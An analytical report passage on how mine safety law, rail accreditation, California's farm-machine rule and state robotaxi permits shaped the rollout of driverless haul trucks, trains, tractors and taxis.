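
Freeport-McMoRan began converting its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona to driverless trucks in 2023. It built a command centre, upgraded the communications network, widened roads and set up an isolated zone for the trucks, according to Pitts in the trade magazine Skillings. All 33 driverless trucks were running by August 2025, while seven crewed trucks worked in a separate area. Some hazards remain even on a prepared site. The Australian code lists skidding trucks, outdated survey maps, and intersections that exist in the software but are unmarked on the ground.

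### From the first fleets to China's coal mines

Komatsu, the Japanese equipment maker, introduced its driverless system commercially in 2008 at a copper mine in Chile. Rio Tinto began using it the same year in the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia. Caterpillar, Komatsu's American rival, followed in 2013 with fleets at two more Pilbara mines, according to its *Milestone* (2022).

The trucks spread slowly at first. Mining Technology, a trade site that publishes counts by the research firm GlobalData, put the world total at 476 in May 2020. NIOSH, the American workplace safety research institute, estimates that surface mines use more than 48,500 large haul trucks, so about 1% were driverless after 12 years. Growth has been much faster since. Mining Technology reported 3,832 driverless trucks in July 2025, up 84% in a year, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in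 the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives 5,684 for July 2026.

| GlobalData count | World | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 476 | 381 | – |
| May 2021 | 769 | 561 | – |
| May 2022 | 1,068 | 706 | 69 |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | 975 | – |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | – | 3,843 |

Almost all the recent growth has been in China. Outside China, the total rose from 1,518 in July 2024 to 1,742 a year later and 1,841 in July 2026, an increase of less than 6% in the final year. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada.

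### Why the truck counts disagree

None of these figures is an exact count of driverless trucks. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024) and GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025), which announced the following year's edition, both include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which could run driverless but may still have a driver. Australia's count fell from the 975 that S&P Global (2023) reported to 927 fourteen months later. Mines are unlikely to have put drivers back in that many trucks, so GlobalData may have revised its method or its records.

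Part of China's rise may also come from better counting. A Chinese industry alliance cited by CNMRA counted about 4,100 vehicles delivered to the country's open-pit mines, including test vehicles. The alliance's statement is undated, but it includes a forecast for 2025 and lists nearly 1,400 of the vehicles as delivered in the current year. By its count, about 2,700 must therefore have been delivered by the end of 2024 at the latest, when GlobalData's most recent figure for China was 562. In Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, GlobalData's head of mining research, David Kurtz, described a rapid rise in "the number identified in China", wording that leaves room for better counting.

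Manufacturers count different things again. As Skillings points out, Komatsu's 1,000 are trucks it has commissioned. The Chinese software company EACON has delivered more than 3,000, many of them other makers' trucks fitted with its system. An order for 800 from the truck maker Tonly is only a contract. Estimates for a single mining company can differ threefold. Pitts gives Rio Tinto more than 130 driverless trucks, GlobalData gave it 305 in 2025, and Canadian Mining Journal's *Fortescue extends autonomous mining truck agreement with Caterpillar* gives it over 400. The lowest figure comes from a company profile that is probably out of date.

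The truck Komatsu delivered to Nevada carries 290 tonnes, while the Chinese models in the largest recent orders carry about 90 tonnes. China has about two-thirds of the trucks but a smaller share of the hauling capacity.

### What mine safety law requires

A mine is private land, but its owner still answers to a safety regulator. In Western Australia, the law used to require something close to prior permission. Under a 1994 act, a company proposing a new mine had to submit a project management plan, and the 2015 code refers to the plan's "approval requirements". The department regarded adding driverless trucks to an existing mine as a substantial change and asked for an addendum to the plan. The company had to describe the navigation system, the control room, what the trucks would do if something failed, and how it would train people and handle emergencies. The code calls automation "a commercial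 decision" but says companies must show the regulator they can manage the change safely.

That law did not deal specifically with driverless trucks. According to PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes*, this was why the state's working group wrote the code. The code is guidance, and a company may use another method that is at least as safe. It does not cover machines that run on rails, such as Rio Tinto's driverless trains.

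New legislation took effect on 31 March 2022 (Tancredi, 2022, *New Work Health and Safety Regulations for WA mining industry*) and replaced the project management plan with notification. A mine that plans a "high risk mining activity" must send the regulator a notice with a risk assessment and the relevant safety procedures, then wait for a set period (WA Government Gazette, 2022, *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022*). The WA Government's *Compliance forms for mining and exploration* lists introducing or substantially changing "externally-controlled" mobile plant among these activities. This appears to cover driverless trucks, which take their instructions from a control system elsewhere.

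The regulator has little room to refuse, because it must acknowledge any complete notice. If it has not objected by the end of the waiting period, the law treats the notice as acknowledged. The period varies by activity. WA Government's *Notification of high risk mining activity* lists 45 days for a dredge, and another WA Government form lists 15 days for explosives in hot ground. The same regulations are stricter about radiation, where a mine may not start work until the regulator has approved its plan. The state chose not to require such approval for driverless trucks, although it could have.

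After the waiting period, the mine must still run the trucks as the notice described and keep them from endangering anyone, so far as is reasonably practicable. A company that fails to do so can be fined A$35,000. That is a small sum for BHP, but inspectors can also halt work, which would cost far more.

American law is looser. Early in 2019, officials of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) met the Nevada Mining Association, whose members were unsure how rules written for crewed machines applied to driverless ones. They wanted to know, for instance, whether they had to chock a driverless vehicle's wheels. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the officials replied that safety standards do not apply where no miner is in danger, and told companies not to file petitions for modification, the mine law's equivalent of a waiver, for such standards.

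Answers given at a meeting are easier to reverse than a written rule. MSHA's *Final Rule* of December 2023 has since added a general duty for mines to keep a written safety programme for surface mobile equipment. According to JD Supra, the agency does not have to approve the programme, although inspectors may review it. So neither Western Australia nor the United States now requires a mine to get approval before running driverless trucks.

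A mine in either place doesn't need permission from a road authority. On a public road, a truck normally needs registration and has to meet vehicle standards that assume a driver's seat, and some states also require a permit to operate without a driver. None of these requirements applies inside the mine. At the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, 100 electric trucks have no cab. In many countries, a company would need an exemption to put such a vehicle on public roads.

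### The Jimblebar collision

In 2014 a driverless truck hit a crewed water cart at BHP's Jimblebar mine in the Pilbara. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*, the cart's driver did not know the truck would turn across his path, and the truck was going too fast to avoid him. He had only minor injuries. The truck was following its route, so the failure was in how the mine shared information between the control system and nearby drivers.

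Western Australia approved its code the following year. The working group took about 18 months, so it may have begun before the collision, but much of the code concerns this kind of encounter. The code calls for mines to separate vehicles, set rules for where they must mix, and tell people when routes or software change. It also sorts incidents by danger, so a mine must report a truck that fails to stop on command or moves without a command, but need not report one that fails to start.

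Caterpillar, which supplied the Jimblebar fleet, said in 2022 that its driverless trucks had covered nearly 200 million kilometres without a lost-time injury, one serious enough to keep someone off work. The collision is consistent with this claim if the water-cart driver was back for his next shift, because the measure leaves out collisions that keep nobody off work. The figure also does not compare driverless trucks with crewed ones on similar sites.

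There is still good reason to expect driverless trucks to improve safety. NIOSH attributes nearly a quarter of American mining deaths in 2017 and 2018 to haul trucks, and a driverless truck has no one in the cab who could be killed. This may help explain why mine regulators have been so accommodating, since their job is to protect workers and the machine removes a worker from danger. Road regulators also have to consider pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to share the street with driverless vehicles.

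### Did mines come first because of the law?

Western Australia had more driverless trucks than anywhere else in the 2010s, even though its regulator expected to approve a plan first. That makes it a poor example of deployment moving to where no permission is needed, though mines are often cited as one. American mines had a more permissive regulator but adopted the trucks more slowly. Pitts describes Bagdad as the first major American mine to go fully driverless, a conversion that Freeport planned to finish at the end of 2025. Uncertainty about the rules may have discouraged some American operators before 2019, much as Smith thought it might discourage carmakers, but it does not explain why Freeport waited until 2023 to begin.

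The 2022 change in Western Australian law is another test of whether the need for approval was limiting the number of trucks. If it was, the number should have risen faster once notification replaced approval. Australia's count grew by 47% in the year to May 2021 and 26% in the next. It grew by 38% in the year after the change, but then by only 5% over the following 26 months. The new law had little to do with the 38% rise, because BHP already planned to automate up to 500 trucks in Western Australia and Queensland through 2023, as Mining Technology reported in 2022. The test is rough because the national figures include states with other mine laws, but they show no sign that companies had been waiting for the rule to change.

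Cost explains the pattern better. A truck that runs around the clock needs at least four drivers to cover the shifts and days off, and the operator of a remote Pilbara mine has to fly in, house and feed them. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a crewed one, with costs about 15% lower. These are the company's own figures, from mines well suited to the technology. If a crewed truck works 6,000 hours a year, an extra 700 hours each would let 70 driverless trucks do the work of 78 crewed ones.

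The mine has to weigh that saving against the cost of a control room, a wireless network and better roads, much of which is the same for a small fleet as for a large one. If that fixed cost were $30 million, it would come to about $430,000 a truck in a fleet of 70 and $2 million a truck in a fleet of 15. Caterpillar said in 2022 that the early adopters had fleets of more than 70 trucks, but that automation was becoming worthwhile at mines with fewer than 15.

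Expense accounts for much of the slow spread of driverless trucks between 2008 and 2020, when the law in Western Australia hardly changed. A few very large iron-ore mines could justify the expense, but most others could not. Haul trucks also last for many years, so a mine that did not want to convert its fleet might wait until it was due to buy a new one. In the model from the first section, the trucks at these early mines were both reliable and lawful, and the long delay was in the roll-out. At other mines, the technology may not have been ready either. The code warns that geologically complex deposits may be hard to mine with driverless trucks.

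The later boom also followed changes in supply. In 2024 Caterpillar and Komatsu had made 74% of the trucks whose brand GlobalData knew. Two years later the leading makers were two Chinese companies, Tonly and LGMG. Companies such as EACON and California's Pronto were also adding driverless systems to trucks that mines already owned. In 2020 the Chinese government had also set a goal of driverless haulage at open-pit coal mines by 2025.

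At Norton Gold Fields in Western Australia, EACON's first six trucks began running without safety drivers on the day shift only. The code advises mines to begin small, though the regulations do not require such a cautious start. At a site like this, the speed of expansion depends on how well the trucks perform and how quickly the staff learn to work with them.

The law also did not push these trucks onto mine sites from public roads, since nobody wanted a 290-tonne haul truck on a public road. It could more plausibly have pushed software companies towards mining, because they could have chosen cars or freight trucks instead. But driverless cars were not ready for the road in 2008, and removing every road rule that year would not have produced a robotaxi service. Only six of the eleven finalists completed the course in the Urban Challenge, a race that the American defence research agency DARPA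 had held a few months earlier on a closed air base.

The law did help mines through property rights. The owner of a pit can keep the public out, train everyone who enters and close a road whenever the trucks need it. Operators of driverless freight trucks on private oilfield roads benefit from the same right. A city street is harder for a machine partly because the public has a legal right to use it. Even if cities required no permits for driverless vehicles, engineers would still have to build vehicles that could cope with anyone who used the street.

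## Private land with a regulator: Rio Tinto's trains and California's tractors

A company can own the land and still need a regulator's approval for what it runs there. Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks in the Pilbara in 2008, but the trains that carry its ore to the coast on its own railway had drivers aboard until 2018. In California, a grower who owns a vineyard can still break workplace law by running a tractor there with nobody at the controls.

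### Rio Tinto's ten years

A loaded train on this railway is about 2.4 km long and carries 28,000 tonnes of ore. The average round trip is 800 km and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading, so drivers have to change over along the way. Under AutoHaul, Rio Tinto's driverless system, controllers in Perth, 1,500 km away, set the route, and computers on board and in the control centre drive the train. The company expected to gain two hours of running time per train per day by not stopping to change drivers, according to Engineering News' *World’s biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains*. It had 41 trains in 2012, according to *Rio Tinto invests US$518 million in autonomous trains*, so the gain would have been 82 hours a day, about what three extra trains could supply.

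Rio Tinto tried out an automated train in 2008 as part of its Mine of the Future programme, according to a timeline in a company presentation (Rio Tinto, 2014). It planned to spend $371 million on driverless trains, but the business case limited progress for the first few years. The company put the project on hold in 2009 because the financial crisis had weakened demand for ore. ZDNet's *Rio Tinto reboots robot trains for US$518m* describes the restart in 2012, with the first driverless train due in 2014 and the whole system in 2015.

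After the restart, engineering caused the delay. In April 2016 Rio Tinto was still testing, after more than 75,000 km of trials on the main line, and the delay made it cut its 2017 production forecast, according to Mining Technology's *Rio Tinto trims Australian iron ore production*. That June Andrew Harding, who ran the iron-ore business, told a reporter that the company had underestimated the mechanical work and was still working carefully through software upgrades. When the company moved completion to the end of 2018, iTnews' *Rio Tinto reignites driverless trains* reported that some financial analysts had heard the system might have "fatal flaws".

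Trains began to run in autonomous mode in the first quarter of 2017, with a driver aboard to monitor them. That October, one covered nearly 100 km with nobody aboard while staff of the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) watched from the ground and the control centre, according to Mining Magazine's *Rio Tinto pilots driverless rail system*. By the end of March 2018, about 65% of all train kilometres were in autonomous mode (Rio Tinto, 2018). The company announced on 18 May that the regulator had granted accreditation. The first driverless delivery followed on 10 July, travelling 280 km from Tom Price to the port of Cape Lambert. The programme's cost then stood at $940 million, according to Rio Tinto (2018). Driverless trains were running across the whole network in 2019 and had covered more than 4.5 million km, according to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in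 Pilbara*.

### How much of the delay was approval

When Rio Tinto explained the delay in 2016, it blamed machinery and software and did not say how much time it had lost waiting for approval. The dates allow a rough estimate. The first driverless delivery came about four years later than planned, and for most of that time the technology was not ready. Only the period when the trains drove themselves with drivers still aboard can count towards the permission gap. That period lasted at most 16 months, from the first quarter of 2017 to accreditation.

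Even 16 months probably overstates the wait for permission. A train that runs well with a driver watching is not necessarily ready to run without one, and by May 2018 the company had reported only one long driverless trip, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*. Accreditation came seven months after that trip. In early 2018, trains still covered about a third of the distance outside autonomous mode. These facts best fit a permission gap of seven months or less, out of a four-year delay.

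Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, remembered the approval as harder than those months suggest. He said in National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* that getting the regulator "across the line" was one of the biggest challenges. Independent assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia had to sign off on the system's safety. So some of the time that Rio Tinto attributed to software probably went into tests and documents for the assessors. A careful owner would have done much of that work anyway, because a runaway train of 28,000 tonnes could seriously damage the owner's port.

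The regulator had good reason to take an interest in a private railway, because Rio Tinto can't close 1,700 km of track to people who need to cross it, as it can close a pit to strangers. The line has 42 public level crossings and another 61 for farms and public services. Rio Tinto put cameras on all the public crossings and upgraded their safety equipment.

The railway operator holds the accreditation, much as a drone company holds an air carrier certificate. The regulator, ONRSR, gave approvals before the driverless system was finished. Its slides, by Doggett (2023), list four stages: passive, driver assist, attended and driverless. Rio Tinto first got approval for a single movement in a yard, then for a series of journeys under controlled conditions. This let the company collect evidence on the railway while it was still fixing the software, and it took ONRSR's staff on test runs early.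 In the model from the first section, the engineering and the review overlapped, which is a large part of why the gap at the end was short.

Other Pilbara miners faced the same rail law, but they also had commercial reasons not to run driverless trains, and quicker accreditation would have done little to change their minds. In 2016 BHP and Fortescue told Engineering News that they had no plans for driverless trains, and a manager at Roy Hill, which had just begun exporting, said the return on the investment was "not there yet". A Citigroup analyst put rail at about $2 of the cost of a tonne of ore, so even a large percentage cut in rail costs would save little per tonne.

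The ten-year difference between Rio Tinto's driverless trucks and its driverless trains is weak evidence about the effects of mine law and rail law. The two cases share a company and a region but involve different machines. A driverless truck can stop within a short distance when its system is uncertain, and Komatsu could spread the cost of developing one over many mines. For the trains, Rio Tinto had to fit a new system to a working railway and pay for it alone.

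### California's rule and the petitions against it

California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health, known as Cal/OSHA, enforces workplace safety law, while the separate California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board writes the rules. Since 1977, one rule has required any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. The board wanted to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving tractors. According to the board's *OSHSB Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019), a narrow exception lets the operator work from beside the machine if the operator stays within 10 feet of the controls and the machine goes no faster than two miles per hour.

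The rule is stricter than a permit system because a company cannot qualify by passing a review. It can only ask Cal/OSHA for a variance, which is a waiver of a workplace safety rule. State rules for self-driving cars don't apply because they cover public roads.

In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a trade group, petitioned California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow driverless farm machines as long as farmers followed the makers' instructions. Cal/OSHA visited two sites that used related technology and found very little data on safety. The board denied the petition in May 2019 in its *Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2019).

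Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, tried next. After two years of discussions with Cal/OSHA, it received an experimental variance for two farms in 2021. That December it petitioned for a general exception with conditions. Each tractor system would work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator aboard, then for another 500 hours across all four seasons with a remote operator on site. Any accident or close call would keep it from moving to the next stage. The tractor would also have to stop before anyone came within seven feet.

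The board's own staff recommended setting up an advisory committee. Cal/OSHA recommended denying the petition because there were too few data to show that the tractor was as safe as a human operator, and the board agreed, according to the *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*. The board considered new rules premature until the trial was complete. It voted four to three to deny the petition on 16 June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor’s Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*.

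The board had a point about the data. Monarch reported more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call. If nothing goes wrong in *n* hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. For 1,300 hours, that is one incident about every 430 hours, and a busy farm would log that many hours within months. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, Monarch would have needed 300,000 hours without an incident, which would take nearly two centuries at the pace of its first ten months.

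The same arithmetic also weakens the board's position, because a trial on two farms could never have produced the evidence the board was waiting for. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at UC Davis, told the board that some kinds of accident would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in real fields, and that the variance had no clear criteria for moving to wider use, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. Unlike the Australian rail regulator, the board had not set out steps leading to driverless operation.

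### What the unions and farmworker advocates feared

Labour groups opposed the petition mainly on safety grounds. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation wanted the new technology used with an operator still aboard who could step in if it failed. The United Food and Commercial Workers' regional council objected that Monarch's proposal required neither a regulator's review of the technology nor reports to Cal/OSHA. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation argued that the trial's clean record proved little, because a trained operator had been aboard throughout. She worried that a worker loading a bin could stumble into the tractor's path. Agri-Pulse's *Labor groups aim to block autonomous tractors in California* sets out all three arguments.

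Several board members added that the trial farms had no union. Many farmworkers are immigrants who can easily lose their jobs, so a record without close calls might only mean that nobody dared to report one. More trial hours from the same two farms would not easily answer that objection.

Farm groups reply that tractor rollovers are the leading cause of fatal farm accidents, and that a rollover can't crush a driver who isn't on the tractor. They are right about drivers, but Katten was talking about people on foot. Mines protect people on foot by keeping them away from driverless trucks. Vineyards often can't do that at harvest, because the tractor has to move slowly beside the pickers.

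### From the 2024 memo to the failed compromise of 2026

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA said in a memo that farmers may use driverless machines where no employees are present. It reasoned that a field without employees is not a workplace under its authority. This applies regardless of who owns the field. The memo suits spraying, since workers should keep out of the spray anyway. But Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told Rice Farming that for many types of farm work "you need to have people around".

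The board set up an advisory committee that November. It found almost no hard data on injuries from driverless tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors. Other places had let farmers learn by trial and error, as Thierer recommends, but had not recorded the results in a form a regulator could use.

A year later the board's staff offered four options, which Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes:

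- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, as California does for self-driving cars.
- Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before farmers may use it.
- Make no new rule for now.

Cal/OSHA suggested limits of 500 pounds, 20 horsepower and two miles per hour for light machines. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* noted that some ride-on lawnmowers exceed them. The equipment makers feared that a process like the one for cars could take close to a decade. On 20 November 2025, the board declined to vote and told the committee to look for something faster, according to the Association of Equipment Manufacturers' *California Advocacy* (2025).

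Farm groups then turned to the legislature. In the summer of 2026, they and legislative leaders agreed on a text that would have allowed driverless farm machines across the state and required reports of injuries and displaced workers. The legislature left this text out of the employment bill it passed on 31 August. California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) attributes the omission to opposition from labour and calls California the only state that still prohibits such machines. The Farm Bureau was a party to the dispute, so its explanation may be one-sided, but the 1977 rule clearly survived.

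### Would Californian growers buy them?

Agtonomy, a San Francisco Bay Area company that makes software for driverless tractors, says it operates freely in every other state, and it applied for a variance in California in January 2025. Together, these facts are fairly strong evidence that the rule blocks some deployment. Little also says that similar machines already work without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides, where the farm rule does not apply.

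It is less certain how much deployment the rule blocks. The industry supports its case with statements like Agtonomy's, but gives no count of driverless tractors at work in the other 49 states. Orchards and vineyards in Washington and Oregon would be a much better comparison than Midwestern grain farms, because a tractor on a grain farm usually works in an empty field, and California has allowed that since the memo. If growers in those two states use large numbers of driverless tractors around their crews, the rule is what limits that work in California. If they rarely do, the machines are either not ready or too expensive.

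The machines for such crops still seem to be at an early stage. In late 2025 John Deere, the largest American tractor maker, had only begun trials of a driverless orchard tractor, and changing California's rule in 2019 or 2022 would not have put that model on sale. But testing in California might have made some machines available sooner. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture* reports that Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers argued that the rule hampers the trials that would supply the board's missing data. Start-ups also have little time to wait. An investor told the board that young farm-technology companies raise money on 18-month timelines, and Monarch's variance alone had taken longer than that.

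The industry's account of the benefits weakens its complaint somewhat. Its leaders told Western Livestock Journal that for now the return often comes from using less fuel and pesticide rather than from saving labour. A tractor that steers and sprays precisely can deliver many of those savings with an operator in the seat, which California already permits. The rule hurts growers most when they can't find a driver, or when one person could look after several tractors. Farm groups say driver shortages are common in California. If so, demand there should be at least as strong as in other states once the machines are ready.

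## Robotaxis: permits in California, open roads in Arizona and Texas

California forbids driverless tractors beside farmworkers, but since 2022 it has let driverless taxis carry paying passengers if two state agencies approve the company first. Texas has allowed driverless taxis since 2017 and Arizona since 2018, both with very little paperwork. Alphabet's Waymo runs much the same system in all three states, but in September 2026 more than half of its cars were in California.

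### California's two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousines, decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. A company that wants to sell driverless rides normally collects these permissions:

1. A DMV testing permit, to drive on public roads with a trained safety driver at the wheel.
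2. A DMV driverless testing permit, to drive with nobody at the wheel. The company must stay in contact with the car and give the police a plan for dealing with it.
3. A CPUC pilot permit, to carry passengers free of charge.
4. A DMV deployment permit, to offer the cars to the public within a defined area and set of conditions.
5. A CPUC deployment permit, to charge fares.

The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a deployment permit, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)'s *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV and reviews the company's passenger safety plan, which must explain, for example, how a blind passenger will find the right car and what the company will do if a hostile stranger approaches it. The commissioners vote on a company's first application to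 charge for driverless rides. Their staff can approve later changes, and anyone may protest. A company that wants to serve a new area needs the DMV's approval again, and then the CPUC's if the change materially affects its passenger safety plan.

By August 2026 only Waymo was allowed to charge for driverless rides in California, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), from the trade newsletter Road to Autonomy. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox was giving free rides in San Francisco. The Chinese company WeRide had a pilot permit for the San José area but could not charge fares or carry the general public. The Californian company Nuro could test without drivers in two counties at up to 45 mph.

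Road to Autonomy treats the permits as the source of Waymo's lead. The permits probably do protect that lead, since a newcomer has to go through every stage Waymo has already completed. But Waymo's rivals also had far less driverless experience, and the newsletter doesn't mention any rival with a pending application to charge fares.

### Arizona, Texas and New York

In a 2015 executive order, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told state agencies to support self-driving cars. A licensed employee or contractor still had to monitor each car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The following year Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because a driver was in charge. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The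 Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that the state required "no special permits or licensing."

Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona because California required a test permit that Uber would not apply for. The permit cost $150, and about twenty other companies already held one. In March 2018, one of Uber's cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state about a week later.

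Earlier that month, Ducey had signed a second order that allowed cars to run with nobody inside. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary, a company had to send the state a written statement that its vehicle met the legal requirements, and the vehicle had to reach a safe state if its system failed. A 2021 statute requires that statement and a plan for dealing with the police, according to the Arizona House of Representatives. It also exempts cars that no human can drive from having mirrors, windscreen wipers or a windscreen. Companies notify the state but do not need its prior permission. Paid service did require an ordinary ride-hailing permit, which Waymo obtained in early 2018, Smart Cities Dive reported. The permit did not involve a review of how well the cars drove.

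Texas came even closer to allowing driverless cars by default. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, in force since 1 September 2017, lets a car drive itself whether or not a human is present. The car must be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, meet federal standards, and be registered and insured. The system's owner counts as the operator for traffic offences. Cities and state agencies may not add their own rules. Only one legislator voted against the act.

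In 2025 Texas replaced this with a requirement that companies obtain authorisation before running driverless cars commercially. The state began enforcing it on 28 May 2026. This is formally prior permission, but the applicant mainly certifies that its vehicles meet conditions close to those of 2017, can stop safely after a failure, and are covered by a plan for emergency crews. The authorisation is free and never expires, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The larger change is that the state can now restrict or revoke a company's authorisation if its cars endanger people.

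New York still requires a human behind the wheel. It let Waymo test eight cars with safety drivers, but those permits expired on 31 March 2026, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*. The month before, Governor Kathy Hochul had withdrawn a proposal to allow limited commercial service outside New York City. Like Monarch in California, a company there has no review it could pass to operate without a driver. The rule is enough to keep driverless taxis out, but nobody can say when they would otherwise have been ready for Manhattan, since Waymo never ran there without a driver. Waymo's first winter in Denver should at least show how well its cars handle snow.

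### When Waymo could start and when it did

For each place, the table compares the date the law first allowed Waymo to sell driverless rides with the date Waymo began selling them.

| Place | Paid driverless service lawful | Service began | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | March 2018 | October 2020 | 2 years 7 months |
| San Francisco | 10 August 2023 | Later that summer | Weeks |
| Los Angeles | 1 March 2024 | April 2024 | About 6 weeks |
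| San José | 19 May 2025 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| Austin | September 2017 | March 2025 | 7 years 6 months |
| Houston, Dallas, San Antonio | September 2017 | February 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| San Diego | 14 August 2026 | About 1 September 2026 | Under 3 weeks |
| New York | Not yet | – | – |

Waymo usually admits a limited group of riders first, so the start dates are earlier than the dates when anyone could ride. It began service in the three Texas cities on 24 February 2026, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026), but did not open Houston to everyone until August.

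The law cannot explain the wait in Phoenix and Texas. Waymo started a paid service in Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers in the cars, and did not open a driverless service to the public until almost two years later. Paying those drivers cancelled most of the labour savings, so Waymo had a strong reason to remove them as soon as it trusted the system. In Austin, a blind man rode alone in one of Google's prototypes in October 2015, but one successful trip is little evidence that a fleet can make thousands every day.

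Capability probably does not account for all of the delay in Texas. By 2023 Waymo was running driverless cars in both Phoenix and San Francisco, and Austin's streets are hardly more difficult than San Francisco's. But each new city needs maps, a depot, chargers, staff and cars, and Waymo had to choose where to spend its money. The Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported that the three Texas cities opened on the same day as Orlando, Florida, shortly after Waymo had raised $16 billion, partly to pay for more cars. Since Texas and Florida have separate laws, the shared opening date looks like the company's schedule rather than an effect of either law.

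Waymo began carrying its own employees in San Francisco without drivers in March 2022. In December it asked the CPUC for permission to charge the public, which the commission granted 241 days later. The permission gap was at most about 16 months, counting from the first employee rides. It was probably closer to the eight months of the review, because carrying employees is a way to find out whether a system is reliable. The CPUC had set up the application process in 2020, and Cruise, a rival controlled by General Motors, had used it to start charging for night-time rides by June 2022.

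After Phoenix, Waymo expanded to San Francisco, where it needed several permits, rather than Austin, where it needed none. San Francisco was dense, many people there already paid for ride-hailing, and most of Waymo's engineers worked nearby. The company evidently considered these advantages worth the effort of getting the permits.

### The 2026 expansion and the free rides

Waymo has made four requests to the CPUC about driverless fares:

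| Request | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fares, San Francisco | – | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| 18 counties and the Ojai van | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

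The fourth request covered areas where most of the state's population lives, including San Diego and Sacramento. It also covered the Ojai, a minivan that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo.

San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's plan because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, as Waymo's cars had stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025. The agency and its taxi committee also objected that robotaxis would harm the taxi trade, and the agency wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff ruled that these objections were to state policy, which the commission had already settled, and were not grounds for rejecting the plan. California cities therefore have no more power to refuse robotaxis than Texas cities do.

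On 1 May, 93 days after Waymo filed, the staff asked how the company kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during a large disruption. Waymo answered in two weeks. Nobody protested the answer, but approval took another 91 days, and the decision letter gives no reason. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports that the CPUC had suspended the request at one point.

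If the staff had worked as fast as they did on the previous two requests, approval would have come in mid-March, about five months sooner. Although Waymo may have timed its preparations to match the approval it expected, the review probably delayed service in San Diego by weeks rather than months. Waymo had promised service there in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, but did not announce until July that it would soon test there without safety drivers. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that San Diego opened at the same time as Tampa and Denver, which had not been waiting for the CPUC. Waymo had also taken 68 days after the DMV's approval to file the request, compared with eight and nine days for the previous two.

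For the Ojai, the law was a much clearer limit. Waymo could not charge for rides in the van in California until the CPUC approved the vehicle, so it gave them free while the request was pending. The vans were already carrying passengers, so the missing permission affected only the fare. Five days after the approval, Waymo had opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*.

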